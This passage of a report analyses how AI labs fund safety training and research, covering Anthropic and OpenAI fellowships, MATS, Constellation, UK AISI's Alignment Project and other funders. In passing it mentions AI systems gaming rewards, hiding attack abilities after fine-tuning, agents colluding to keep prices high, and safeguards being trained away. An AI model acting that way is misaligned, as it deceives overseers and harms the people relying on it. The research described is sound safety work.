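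The second result is open-source software for tracing "circuits", the chains of internal steps that lead a model to its answer. Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on it, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The software draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features inside the model influenced which others as it produced a particular output. A feature is roughly a pattern of activity that stands for a concept.

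A graph might suggest that a model answered a question about a city by first working out which country the city is in. This is a hypothesis, because the graph only partly reveals the model's steps. A researcher can test it by changing the value of the country feature and running the model again. If the answer changes to fit the new country, the result supports the hypothesis. If nothing happens, the graph was probably misleading. Anthropic says the public release lets researchers run this test on any model the tools support, and annotate and share their graphs. The release may matter more to the field than a single finding, because university groups can now do work that used to require a lab's engineers.

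*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good safety research from bad. Models were given 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, and because this was the best of several models, its lead over chance may be partly luck. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

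Labs are handing more and more of their research to AI systems, but models that can run experiments well and can't tell which are worth running will still need people to choose for them. The human result is also a reason for some caution, since people disagreed with the expert labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

Anthropic has also used some of the fellows' work directly in its business. It describes one fellow's method as a key component of the safeguards on models it has released. It is good that this research protects users, and it also means Anthropic gains more from the program than papers and recruits.

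### The program widens to capabilities

Until spring 2026 the program was about safety and security. In March, Anthropic still said the program was meant to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In a posting that a job board dates to May 1, Anthropic (2026) said it was meant to "foster AI research and engineering talent", and explained that the safety program had gone so well that the company was extending it to other teams. Anthropic also changed its description of the ideal applicant, from someone who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI to someone who wanted AI to be safe and beneficial for society.

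Fellows could now join one of five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, or economics and societal impacts.

The economics and policy projects remain fairly close to the original purpose. They include measuring how AI affects jobs, working out whether more capable models help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity and biology, and looking for early signs that AI systems have begun to speed up their own development. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, is listed as a possible mentor. A safety funder could reasonably have paid for this research, although a company studying the economic effects of its own product has an obvious interest in the results.

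Anthropic listed five sorts of project for the reinforcement learning fellows, and not all of them are safety research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. An "environment" is a set of such tasks together with a way to score them. One sort of project is to build environments that improve Claude, Anthropic's own model, in the fellow's area of expertise, which is plainly capabilities research. Another is to build environments for safety-related tasks. The other three, on training data, how models generalise and training algorithms, could serve either purpose.

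This has a reasonable defence. Many of the failures safety researchers worry about seem to come from reinforcement learning, for instance when a model learns to get a high score without doing the task. People who know how the training works in practice should be better at fixing these failures. Anthropic is also free to fund whatever research it likes, and it did not hide what the new workstreams were for.

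The application process was the weaker part of the plan. All applicants used the same portal, and Anthropic said it would by default consider each of them for every workstream, though it asked for their preferences. Someone could apply because of the program's reputation in safety and be offered work on making Claude better at chemistry or law, which a newcomer with no other offer would find hard to turn down.

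Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem. According to the June copy of the posting, Constellation supports only the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic itself supports those on "capabilities-focused" projects. Anthropic also wrote that it was working to separate the two kinds of application in future rounds.

Whether it has done so is unclear. All five workstreams were still open for the January 2027 cohort when USC Viterbi advertised them in September. In the newest posting, which lists the higher stipend, Anthropic tells applicants to use a form on its own page for the economics and policy workstream. That would fit with a separate application for each workstream. But economics is not capabilities research, so this is little evidence of whether a safety applicant can still end up in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's main announcement for the same cohort presents the program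 as one for AI safety research and does not mention the workstreams on reinforcement learning or machine learning systems.

Anthropic now also uses the word "fellow" for work further from the original program. Its separate *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* scheme will bring in philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars from January to May 2027. They will test how well Claude reasons in their fields and build environments to improve its reasoning, with access to internal tools that fellows in the main program mostly lack. Anthropic hopes the work will help with several subjects, including AI safety. The pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for about four months, well above the roughly $80,000 for a fellow in the main program. Anthropic does not promise in the posting that the work will lead to a paper.

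The wider intake will also make Anthropic's results harder to interpret. The company gives one publication rate for the whole program, and its count of 200 fellows may already include people from the first reinforcement learning group. Its hiring rate covers only fellows who joined the company to work on safety. A fellow who spends four months improving Claude and then takes a job doing similar work would count as a fellow but, on a strict reading, not as a hire.

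## 2025 and 2026: company money and staff in programs run by others

Some of the people who supervise Anthropic's fellows also supervise fellows at MATS, so a newcomer can spend months working with Anthropic's researchers without applying to Anthropic. Anthropic does not run MATS and has given it no cash since at least 2024. Labs also pay into research funds that other organisations run, and OpenAI is tied to a foundation with far more to spend than any of these programs. The labs give up some control in each arrangement, though how much varies a lot.

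### Anthropic's mentors at MATS

One stream at MATS has only Anthropic staff as mentors. Its page, *Anthropic*, lists 11 of them. They include Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Joe Benton, who worked on subliminal learning, circuit tracing and *TASTE* with fellows in Anthropic's own program.

The stream works much like that program. Anthropic holds a pitch session at the start, and fellows have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences. In the second week, each fellow gets a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. The topics are largely the ones Anthropic offers its own fellows.

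The biggest difference is that MATS pays for the stipend, housing and compute, mostly with Coefficient Giving's money. Anthropic gets help on its researchers' projects and contributes little more than the mentors' time. As long as the work is public, it seems fairer to say that a charity is getting experienced supervisors for free than that it is subsidising a company's research. MATS says that projects in this stream usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or co-first author.

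The mentors' time is probably worth much more than the $35,000 in credits that Anthropic gave MATS in 2024. If each of the 11 mentors spends one day a week on the program for 12 weeks, their time is worth about $180,000 to $250,000 per cohort, based on the $350,000 to $500,000 a year that Anthropic will pay its senior residents. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. The one day a week is a guess, but even a quarter of that time would be worth more than the credits within a year.

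The number of MATS mentors who come from labs is harder to establish. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, so if all 11 Anthropic mentors took part, they made up about a tenth of the mentors. Mentors from other labs would add to that share. MATS's *Autumn 2026* advertises mentors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and an earlier stream, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, had a joint application for mentors from the two companies. The share of fellows who work under lab staff could differ from the share of mentors who are lab staff, because mentors take different numbers of fellows.

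Coefficient Giving, a funder that is not a lab, also has staff in this position. MATS lists Jake Mendel, a program officer for technical AI safety there, as a mentor.

MATS still decides who can be a mentor and how many fellows each one gets. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. According to *MATS mentor selection*, the program wanted to choose mentors based on what experts with a range of views thought of different research directions. A lab therefore can't fill MATS with its own projects just by offering more staff, though lab mentors will still do well if the experts favour the kind of research that labs do.

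The same figures suggest that MATS could survive if a lab told its employees to stop mentoring. It had requests for almost three times as many fellows as it could take, so it could probably replace any mentors it lost. The fellows might lose more than the program would. Alumni value references and connections highly, and a reference from an Anthropic employee is presumably very useful to someone who wants to work there. MATS says that people in the Anthropic stream often go on to long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research (a safety nonprofit) and OpenAI.

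People also move between these organisations in other ways. According to Kidd, former MATS staff manage Anthropic's external safety partnerships and helped restart Constellation's Astra Fellowship.

### Constellation's several jobs

Constellation recruits for Anthropic's fellowship and provides workspace to fellows from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also runs its own program, Astra. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes Astra as Constellation's flagship fellowship, with five fully funded months of in-person research in Berkeley.

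Putting these programs in one building lets an Anthropic fellow have lunch with people who work for other organisations and don't share Anthropic's priorities, which would be less likely in Anthropic's own office. Constellation can also apply what it learns about recruiting from one program to the next.

It is unclear who pays for all this. MATS publishes its donations with dates and amounts, but no similar list was found for Constellation. Anthropic may pay Constellation only the cost of recruiting and supporting its fellows, or it may pay enough to help with the rent on the whole building. "Fully funded" describes what Astra fellows receive and does not identify the source of the money.

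If Anthropic left Constellation, it could manage, since it already supports its capabilities fellows without Constellation. The effect on Astra would depend on how much of Constellation's costs are covered by fees from labs, which isn't public. If philanthropists cover most of the costs, Astra would probably carry on much as before. If lab fees cover a large part, Astra's fellows could suffer from a decision unrelated to their program.

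It would be at least as worrying if Constellation closed, as the AI Safety Fund's first administrator did. Astra and the safety side of Anthropic's fellowship would lose the organisation that runs their recruitment, and OpenAI's fellows would need somewhere else to work.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

Mentoring gives a lab a lot of influence for very little money, while the Alignment Project is closer to the opposite, with more company money and less influence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the fund with over £15 million, and a second group of donors joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) is about a fifth of the £27 million total and three-quarters of what OpenAI and Schmidt together put into the Fast Grants.

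According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5%, which is four times the success rate of the Fast Grants. Funded projects received an average of about £450,000 each.

Applicants first sent a short proposal, with no more than 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. Staff whom UK AISI calls research sponsors judged it on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent about three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor.

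A separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decision without the sponsor. This is a sensible precaution, because someone who has spent a month helping to write a proposal will tend to favor it.

### Did OpenAI's money affect the choices?

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant would not "influence the existing process" and would only allow the fund to support more projects that had already been through review.

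The timetable mostly supports this. Full applications were due on October 15, 2025, and UK AISI planned to tell applicants the result by November 19. OpenAI announced its grant three months after that, when UK AISI named the winners. By then the shortlist was several months old. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. If the selection board funded projects in ranked order until the money ran out, OpenAI's contribution let it fund that many more and gave the company no say in which ones.

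But the rules did not require the board to work like that. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder could review and score full applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that the grant agreement would be between the applicant's institution and "the funder(s)", and that projects funded directly by UK AISI should be shorter than the others. OpenAI's money also has its own administrator, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. The Alignment Project therefore looks more like a shared application system than a single fund, and a donor might be able to choose the projects it pays for.

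OpenAI's statement could be true even if the company did choose. The existing process already let donors score applications, so scoring them would not change the process.

There is no sign that OpenAI took this opportunity, and the portfolio doesn't look designed to please it. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals. This approach is very different from OpenAI's, which is to build ever more capable agents. Another grant went to economists at Yale and MIT, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their project is about whether making a system forget things could help shape its behaviour.

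UK AISI did not match donors to projects in its announcement, so other donors may have paid for both of these. OpenAI's claim is probably true for this round, mainly because OpenAI joined late. A lab that joined at the start would have had more chance to influence the result. Anthropic joined at the start, as did Amazon's cloud business, which supplied computing. Neither has made a statement like OpenAI's in the fund's published documents, and UK AISI has not said how much Anthropic gave.

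### Topics, advisers and publication

UK AISI wrote the list of research areas before OpenAI became a donor. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. These areas draw on fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, where a university group with little computing power can compete with an AI lab. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its donation, writing that labs have no advantage in many useful kinds of research.

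The fund's outside advisers help guide it, and two of the seven have links to labs. UK AISI lists Sydney Levine as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not one of the fund's backers. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. Bengio, another adviser, had a stake in the outcome without working for a lab, because the nonprofit he founded won a grant. UK AISI says it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and nothing suggests that the advisers voted on applications. The field is so small that it would be hard to find seven well-qualified advisers with no such links.

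UK AISI's rules on publication are vague. It told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. This is partly to accommodate startups, which could receive investment instead of a grant and might have commercial secrets. OpenAI was clearer about its own Fast Grants, whose results it expected to be public. A researcher who wanted to criticise a donor would be wise to read the agreement closely, particularly because UK AISI says its terms are usually not negotiable.

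The fund has stopped, at least for now. In February 2026, the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The first round had used the whole £27 million. UK AISI and its 15 partners could have given more money for a second round, but evidently they did not do so in time for the summer.

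### Google DeepMind and the multi-agent call

Google DeepMind had a larger role in a $10 million call for proposals that it announced in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) doesn't give each partner's share of the money.

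The call is about what happens when millions of AI agents from different companies deal with one another. Most safety tests cover one model at a time, but an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a large group. For example, shopping agents that each pass every test could still learn to keep prices high together. The partners want researchers to build simulated marketplaces and other test environments, study how networks of agents fail, strengthen the systems that agents use to identify and trust each other, and find ways to monitor large groups of agents.

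Unlike OpenAI in the Alignment Project, Google DeepMind helped to set the topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* credits three papers with inspiring the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. Google has an obvious commercial interest in businesses trusting AI agents. The partners have partly guarded against this by asking whether there is a clear reason to think commercial interests won't solve the problem a project addresses. This question should rule out work Google would do anyway.

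Schmidt Sciences manages the call, but the partners review the applications together, and the partner that funds a project can attach extra conditions. Google DeepMind may therefore help decide who gets the money as well as what it is for. The partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

The terms are otherwise fairly similar to those of the Alignment Project:

| | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
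|---|---|---|
| Manager | UK AISI | Schmidt Sciences |
| Size of grant | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million |
| Length | Usually 6 to 24 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Payment | Monthly, after the work and a progress report | From Schmidt Sciences, usually a year at a time, with later years depending on progress |
| Companies | Can apply | Can join a project but not lead it |
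| Independent researchers | Can apply, usually with a host organisation | Can apply, but need a host or sponsor to receive money |
| PhD students | Can receive pay, but lead only if the university employs them | Can receive pay |

Neither program is meant for training. The Alignment Project does not cover training costs, because UK AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need. UK AISI also told people changing careers that it was less likely to fund them without evidence of successful work in the field. The Fast Grants were much more open to career changers.

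Even so, a professor who wins £450,000 will often spend much of it on students and junior researchers. Some of them will be new to AI safety, especially since UK AISI sought out people in other fields, and they may well become safety researchers without attending a fellowship. The professor chooses them, and the donors probably never learn who they are, so a lab has less influence over individual newcomers through this route than through any other.

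Research grants can also help organisations that train people. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would start fellowships and internships for at least 20 people a year. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which receives contributions from labs. The labs' share is probably small, because the AI Safety Fund's entire second round was only $5.2 million. A research grant may still free up other money for fellows, but calling these lab-funded fellowships would overstate the labs' role.

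### The OpenAI Foundation

By June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants through its AI Resilience program. That is over three and a half times the size of the Alignment Project.

The Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the Foundation also appoints the company's board, so on paper it controls the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience program.

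In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba argues that society needs to prepare for AI much as it once prepared for fire and electricity, with measures such as building codes and testing bodies. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. The program has four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba doesn't break down the first $130 million by area, but an equal split would give model safety a little over $30 million.

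Under model safety, he calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further progress in alignment science. He doesn't mention any fellowship, course or other training program, but all of this work needs trained people, and he also says that society will need "entirely new fields of expertise". There is no evidence yet that the Foundation pays for training, though it would be natural for it to do so at some point.

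The way the Foundation works also makes small grants to newcomers unlikely. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for people looking for money or jobs in the field, listed no AI safety grants from the Foundation in 2025 and estimated that it would give $250 million in 2026. It reported only two staff working on this and no open application process. Two people can make large grants to organisations they already know, which could benefit an established program like MATS, but they can't read thousands of proposals from students or others who need six months' salary. The bulletin's estimate is also somewhat unreliable, partly because it treats the $130 million as grants already made, when Zaremba wrote only that the Foundation was working to finalise them.

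A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would be less directly tied to OpenAI's business than one from the company, because the Foundation has a charitable purpose of its own. But the Foundation's wealth depends heavily on the value of OpenAI. If it paid for an evaluation that led governments to block an OpenAI product, its assets might fall. Good Ventures has much less reason to worry about any one lab's profits.

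The OpenAI Foundation has added at least one board member who might resist this pressure. According to the Foundation, Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and is one of the best-known alignment researchers. He is only one member, however, and there is no public information about how involved the board is in individual grants.

In late September, the Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news from the resilience program. Once the Foundation publishes its list of grants, it should be fairly easy to see whether any money goes to organisations such as MATS, BlueDot Impact or Constellation.

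## April 2026: the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and other new schemes

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot program for outside safety researchers. The announcement came more than two years after OpenAI offered the student fellowships in the Fast Grants. The pilot began on September 14 and ends on February 5, 2027. The first fellows are still working on their projects, so it is too early to judge their results.

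The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is much closer in design to Anthropic's program than to OpenAI's earlier one. Fellows work full-time with a mentor from OpenAI, either remotely or from Constellation's workspace in Berkeley. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent".

### What fellows get

OpenAI promised a monthly stipend and compute in its announcement but gave no amounts. Scholars World, a Nigerian site that advertises scholarships, lists the stipend as $3,850 a week and the compute as up to about $15,000 a month. The site also names 16 OpenAI employees as potential mentors and gives details about student visas, so its information probably comes from OpenAI's application form. The figures are also believable because Anthropic was offering its own fellows the same amounts.

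Over 21 weeks, the stipend comes to about $81,000 and the compute to as much as $71,000. In 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students a similar total, about $150,000, for a whole year.

| | Superalignment Fellowship (2023) | Safety Fellowship (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year | Just under five months |
| Stipend | $75,000 | About $81,000 |
| Research money | $75,000 for compute and other costs | Up to about $71,000 for compute |
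| Open to | Graduate students | Researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Mentor | None required | OpenAI staff |
| Progress reports | A brief email every quarter | None announced |
| Output | Public results | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |

The new terms are better for someone leaving a well-paid job, since few engineers would want to live on the $6,250 a month that the old terms paid. A graduate student might have preferred the old terms, which funded a full year of their own research.

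Applicants need to program well in Python, but they don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. OpenAI checks references, sets technical tests and holds interviews, the last with possible mentors. It closed applications on May 3 and promised answers by July 25, a wait of almost 12 weeks, compared with four for the Fast Grants. OpenAI supports several kinds of visa, while Anthropic sponsors none for its fellows, so OpenAI's program is open to some people who could not join Anthropic's.

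Fellows in Constellation's own program, Astra, work in the same building over roughly the same months. Constellation pays them $8,400 a month, about half of what OpenAI pays, and gives them a similar compute budget. Their prospects still seem good, since more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the number of fellows, their names or their projects. If each of the 16 potential mentors took one fellow, the direct cost would be about $2.4 million, a quarter of the Fast Grants budget. This is little more than a guess, because some mentors may have taken several fellows and others none.

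### More control than in 2023

OpenAI supplies the mentors, who help it choose the fellows. It left the supervision and daily work of its 2023 students to their universities.

OpenAI has some control over topics, though how much is unclear because it has not explained how fellows and mentors choose a project. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, ethics, privacy, severe misuse and "agentic oversight", which means supervising AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The list is broader than the one for the Fast Grants and focuses less on AI smarter than people. OpenAI invites applications from social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. Interpretability, a priority in 2023, is not on the new list, although OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

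OpenAI's terms on publication are vaguer than they used to be. In 2023, it told grantees it expected them to make their results public. It now asks fellows for a "substantial research output" by the end of the program and does not say that the output must be public. OpenAI probably wants most of it published, since it says it is looking for work relevant to other researchers. But a benchmark or dataset can be useful to a company without anyone else seeing it, and the 2023 wording would have better protected a fellow who found something embarrassing to OpenAI.

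Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's public API but have no access to its internal systems. Anthropic has a similar rule for its own fellows but allows for exceptions.

### The New Yorker article

OpenAI posted the announcement on social media at 12:12 p.m., a few hours after The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article was mainly about whether Sam Altman could be trusted, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), but part of it dealt with safety. The reporters wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to interview researchers working on "existential safety", meaning work to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, a company representative replied,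 "That's not, like, a thing."

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reported that Farrow drew attention to the timing on social media. This implied that OpenAI had announced the fellowship to distract from the article.

OpenAI could not have put the program together that morning, because it had to find mentors, arrange desks at Constellation and write an application form. But the reporters had interviewed Altman and put their findings to the company before publication, so OpenAI knew that an article was coming and could have chosen the date with it in mind. No public evidence shows whether it did. The timing is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the announcement, but it is very little evidence of whether the fellowship is any good.

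OpenAI responded to some of the article's claims in the article itself, where it denied keeping its better chips for work that made money. The Next Web nevertheless wrote at the time that the company had not publicly responded to the specific claims. Altman told the reporters that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which Tech Brew called vague.

The fullest reply came from a member of OpenAI's alignment team who writes as roon, in a post that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Roon says the team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programs, with some of the most computing power. He adds that when OpenAI dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. Roon is hardly neutral about his own team, but he has direct knowledge of it.

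### What OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed at least three teams with some connection to safety, and they did quite different jobs. The Superalignment team, which it dissolved in May 2024, did technical research. According to The New Yorker, the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left.

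The third was the Mission Alignment team, which closed in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The Next Web seems to be mistaken in calling the team the successor to Superalignment, perhaps because of the name. Its closure was a much smaller loss to safety research than the end of Superalignment.

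Individual departures may have mattered more than the closures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said people were "individually giving up," not leaving in a coordinated walkout. His count is probably rough, since he is a critic of the company and had already left. Even if he was off by several people, it would have been a serious loss in less than a year.

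There is also a case for closing a separate safety team. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was moving Superalignment researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be cut off. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but agreed that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who sit with the people training a model can change how it is trained, but they may find it harder to object when their manager's main job is to finish the model.

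### Do the fellows replace staff?

The Next Web raised the possibility that OpenAI was using outside fellows in place of its own safety researchers. A company might be tempted to do this because fellows leave after five months and cannot delay a product, yet the company can cite the fellowship as proof that it cares about safety. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* points out that people on such fellowships usually have no authority over releases, and that OpenAI has not explained how it will use their findings in product decisions. If The Next Web's suggestion is right, OpenAI would be replacing people who can notice a problem early and object internally with people who can only study the model after its release.

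The main argument on the other side is that the fellowship can't work without internal staff. Every fellow takes up some of a mentor's time, so OpenAI can't expand the program very far while shrinking the teams that supply the mentors. OpenAI still has such teams. Its *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertises a job on a team that trains models to follow instructions and be honest about their limitations, and puts promising methods into the models OpenAI releases. Its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* advertises a job on a team that builds monitoring tools, including some that check the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. An outside fellow could not easily do either job without internal access. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes other work by OpenAI staff, from attempts to break a model's safeguards to research on how AI could concentrate power. One of the mentors it lists, Gabe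 Wu, is also a potential mentor for OpenAI's fellowship.

The pilot's small size makes replacement unlikely, at least for now. Sixteen fellows working for 21 weeks would do about six and a half years of work. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost about 14 people in 2024. They would have done more than twice as much work in a year, with far better access.

The best evidence would be the number of internal safety staff and their share of OpenAI's computing power, year by year. If both fell while the fellowship grew, it would be reasonable to conclude that fellows were replacing staff, but if both held steady or rose, the fellowship would look like an addition. OpenAI does not seem to publish either figure regularly. Kokotajlo's count and roon's description can't be compared, because they are two years apart and may not cover the same kind of work.

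It is also unclear what OpenAI will do with the fellows' findings. Internal teams would be working with the fellows if they used the findings to change models or hired the people who produced them. But if OpenAI publishes the papers and nobody inside acts on them, the program is doing more for the company's reputation than for the safety of its models. Some of this should become clear in 2027.

Even good figures would not settle the whole disagreement, because people differ about which work counts. When someone asked roon whether his team worked on existential safety, he said it did so as much as the Superalignment team had, for example by looking for deceptive behaviour and monitoring models' written reasoning. thezvi thinks this work is worth doing but mostly improves current models, and he doubts it will be enough for AI much smarter than people. He has the same doubt about Superalignment's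 work, so in his view even fully restoring that team would not have solved the problem.

### Credits for people who already have a salary

Several other companies now support outside safety research, but most of their schemes would not help a newcomer pay the rent.

On August 24, 2026, Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) suggests several lines of work and invites applicants to propose others.

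One suggestion is to test whether training can help defenders more than attackers. A researcher would fine-tune a model on defensive cybersecurity skills, such as detecting intrusions, and then measure how much it had improved at both defence and attack. A larger gain in defence would be encouraging, but the researcher would also have to check that the model had not learned to hide its ability to attack. Another suggestion is to build safeguards that survive later training. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a user with bad intentions can try to train the safeguards away and the developer can't recall the model.

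These are good uses for a fine-tuning service, and $50,000 is more than three months of the compute budget at OpenAI's fellowship. But the offer is only for credits, with no salary or mentor, so it is most useful to someone who already has a job, a university place, or a fellowship that pays for food and housing. The credits probably cost Thinking Machines less than their face value, and they introduce researchers to its product.

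OpenAI runs a much smaller scheme of this kind, the Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months. It particularly encourages early-career researchers with little money to apply. The credits can pay for a first experiment, and a newcomer could use the result to apply for a fellowship.

### Residencies and general research programs

The Anthropic Residency does pay a salary, but Larkin lists it as a research placement for established technical leaders, which rules out recent graduates. Placements last six weeks to six months, and applications are due by November 22, 2026. At the annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, a resident would earn about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks and $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. The residency could bring experienced people into AI research from other fields, which courses for beginners rarely do.

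Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta don't seem to have dedicated safety fellowships like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology reports that Google and DeepMind place students and fellows on research teams for several months, and that some of this work concerns safety. It says Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants, university partnerships and residencies, often on "responsible AI", a broad term that also covers topics such as fairness and reliability. It gives no amounts for any of the three. A student could learn safety research in one of these programs, but would first have to get onto a team that does it. For a newcomer who wants to work with Google DeepMind's safety researchers, applying to MATS is probably more direct.

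## Has lab money made training steadier?

Lab money has made it easier to find a training place in AI safety, but it has done very little to protect programs that already existed. Fellowships run by Anthropic or OpenAI let more people train, but they make MATS's budget no less risky. An independent program becomes steadier only if it gets money that would continue after its main donor stopped giving. The in-kind support that labs have given MATS since 2024 has a stated value of about 1% of the cash MATS received in 2025.

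### How many places the labs add

Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. That averages about 130 a year over the year and a half to autumn 2026. But the first cohort was small, and if nearly everyone else joined after it finished in September 2025, the recent rate is closer to 185 a year. OpenAI's pilot adds perhaps 16.

MATS took about 200 fellows in 2025. For 2026, Kidd planned two cohorts of 120 and an extra one in the autumn. MATS counted 446 past and present fellows when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and its alumni count has since reached 631, an increase of 185. MATS may have grown a little more slowly than planned, or the count may leave out the latest fellows. An estimate of 250 to 350 places a year seems reasonable.

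The labs therefore offer roughly half as many places as MATS. Anthropic's places last four months and MATS's last 10 to 12 weeks, so the labs may provide three-quarters as much research time. This estimate leaves out MATS's extensions and counts every Anthropic fellow, including those who don't work on safety. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many fellows each workstream takes.

Most of these places probably add to the total number of training places rather than replace places elsewhere. Anthropic's program hasn't left MATS with empty places, since MATS turns away about 19 of every 20 applicants. When MATS last published figures, it also had far more offers of mentoring than it could use. Anthropic's researchers have to divide their mentoring time between their own program and the MATS stream they run, so there must be some trade-off, but it looks small.

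Lab money does give people trying to enter the field some security. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for MATS, a good applicant could still try Anthropic, OpenAI or Constellation. But the labs could not take in another 300 people a year without many more mentors, and their own places depend on company budgets. OpenAI's Fast Grants ended after one round.

### Who pays for the field

The November 2026 edition of *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a rough idea of how much each donor spends on AI safety.

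| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | No figure | $100 million |
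| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Long funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund | $0 | $45 million |
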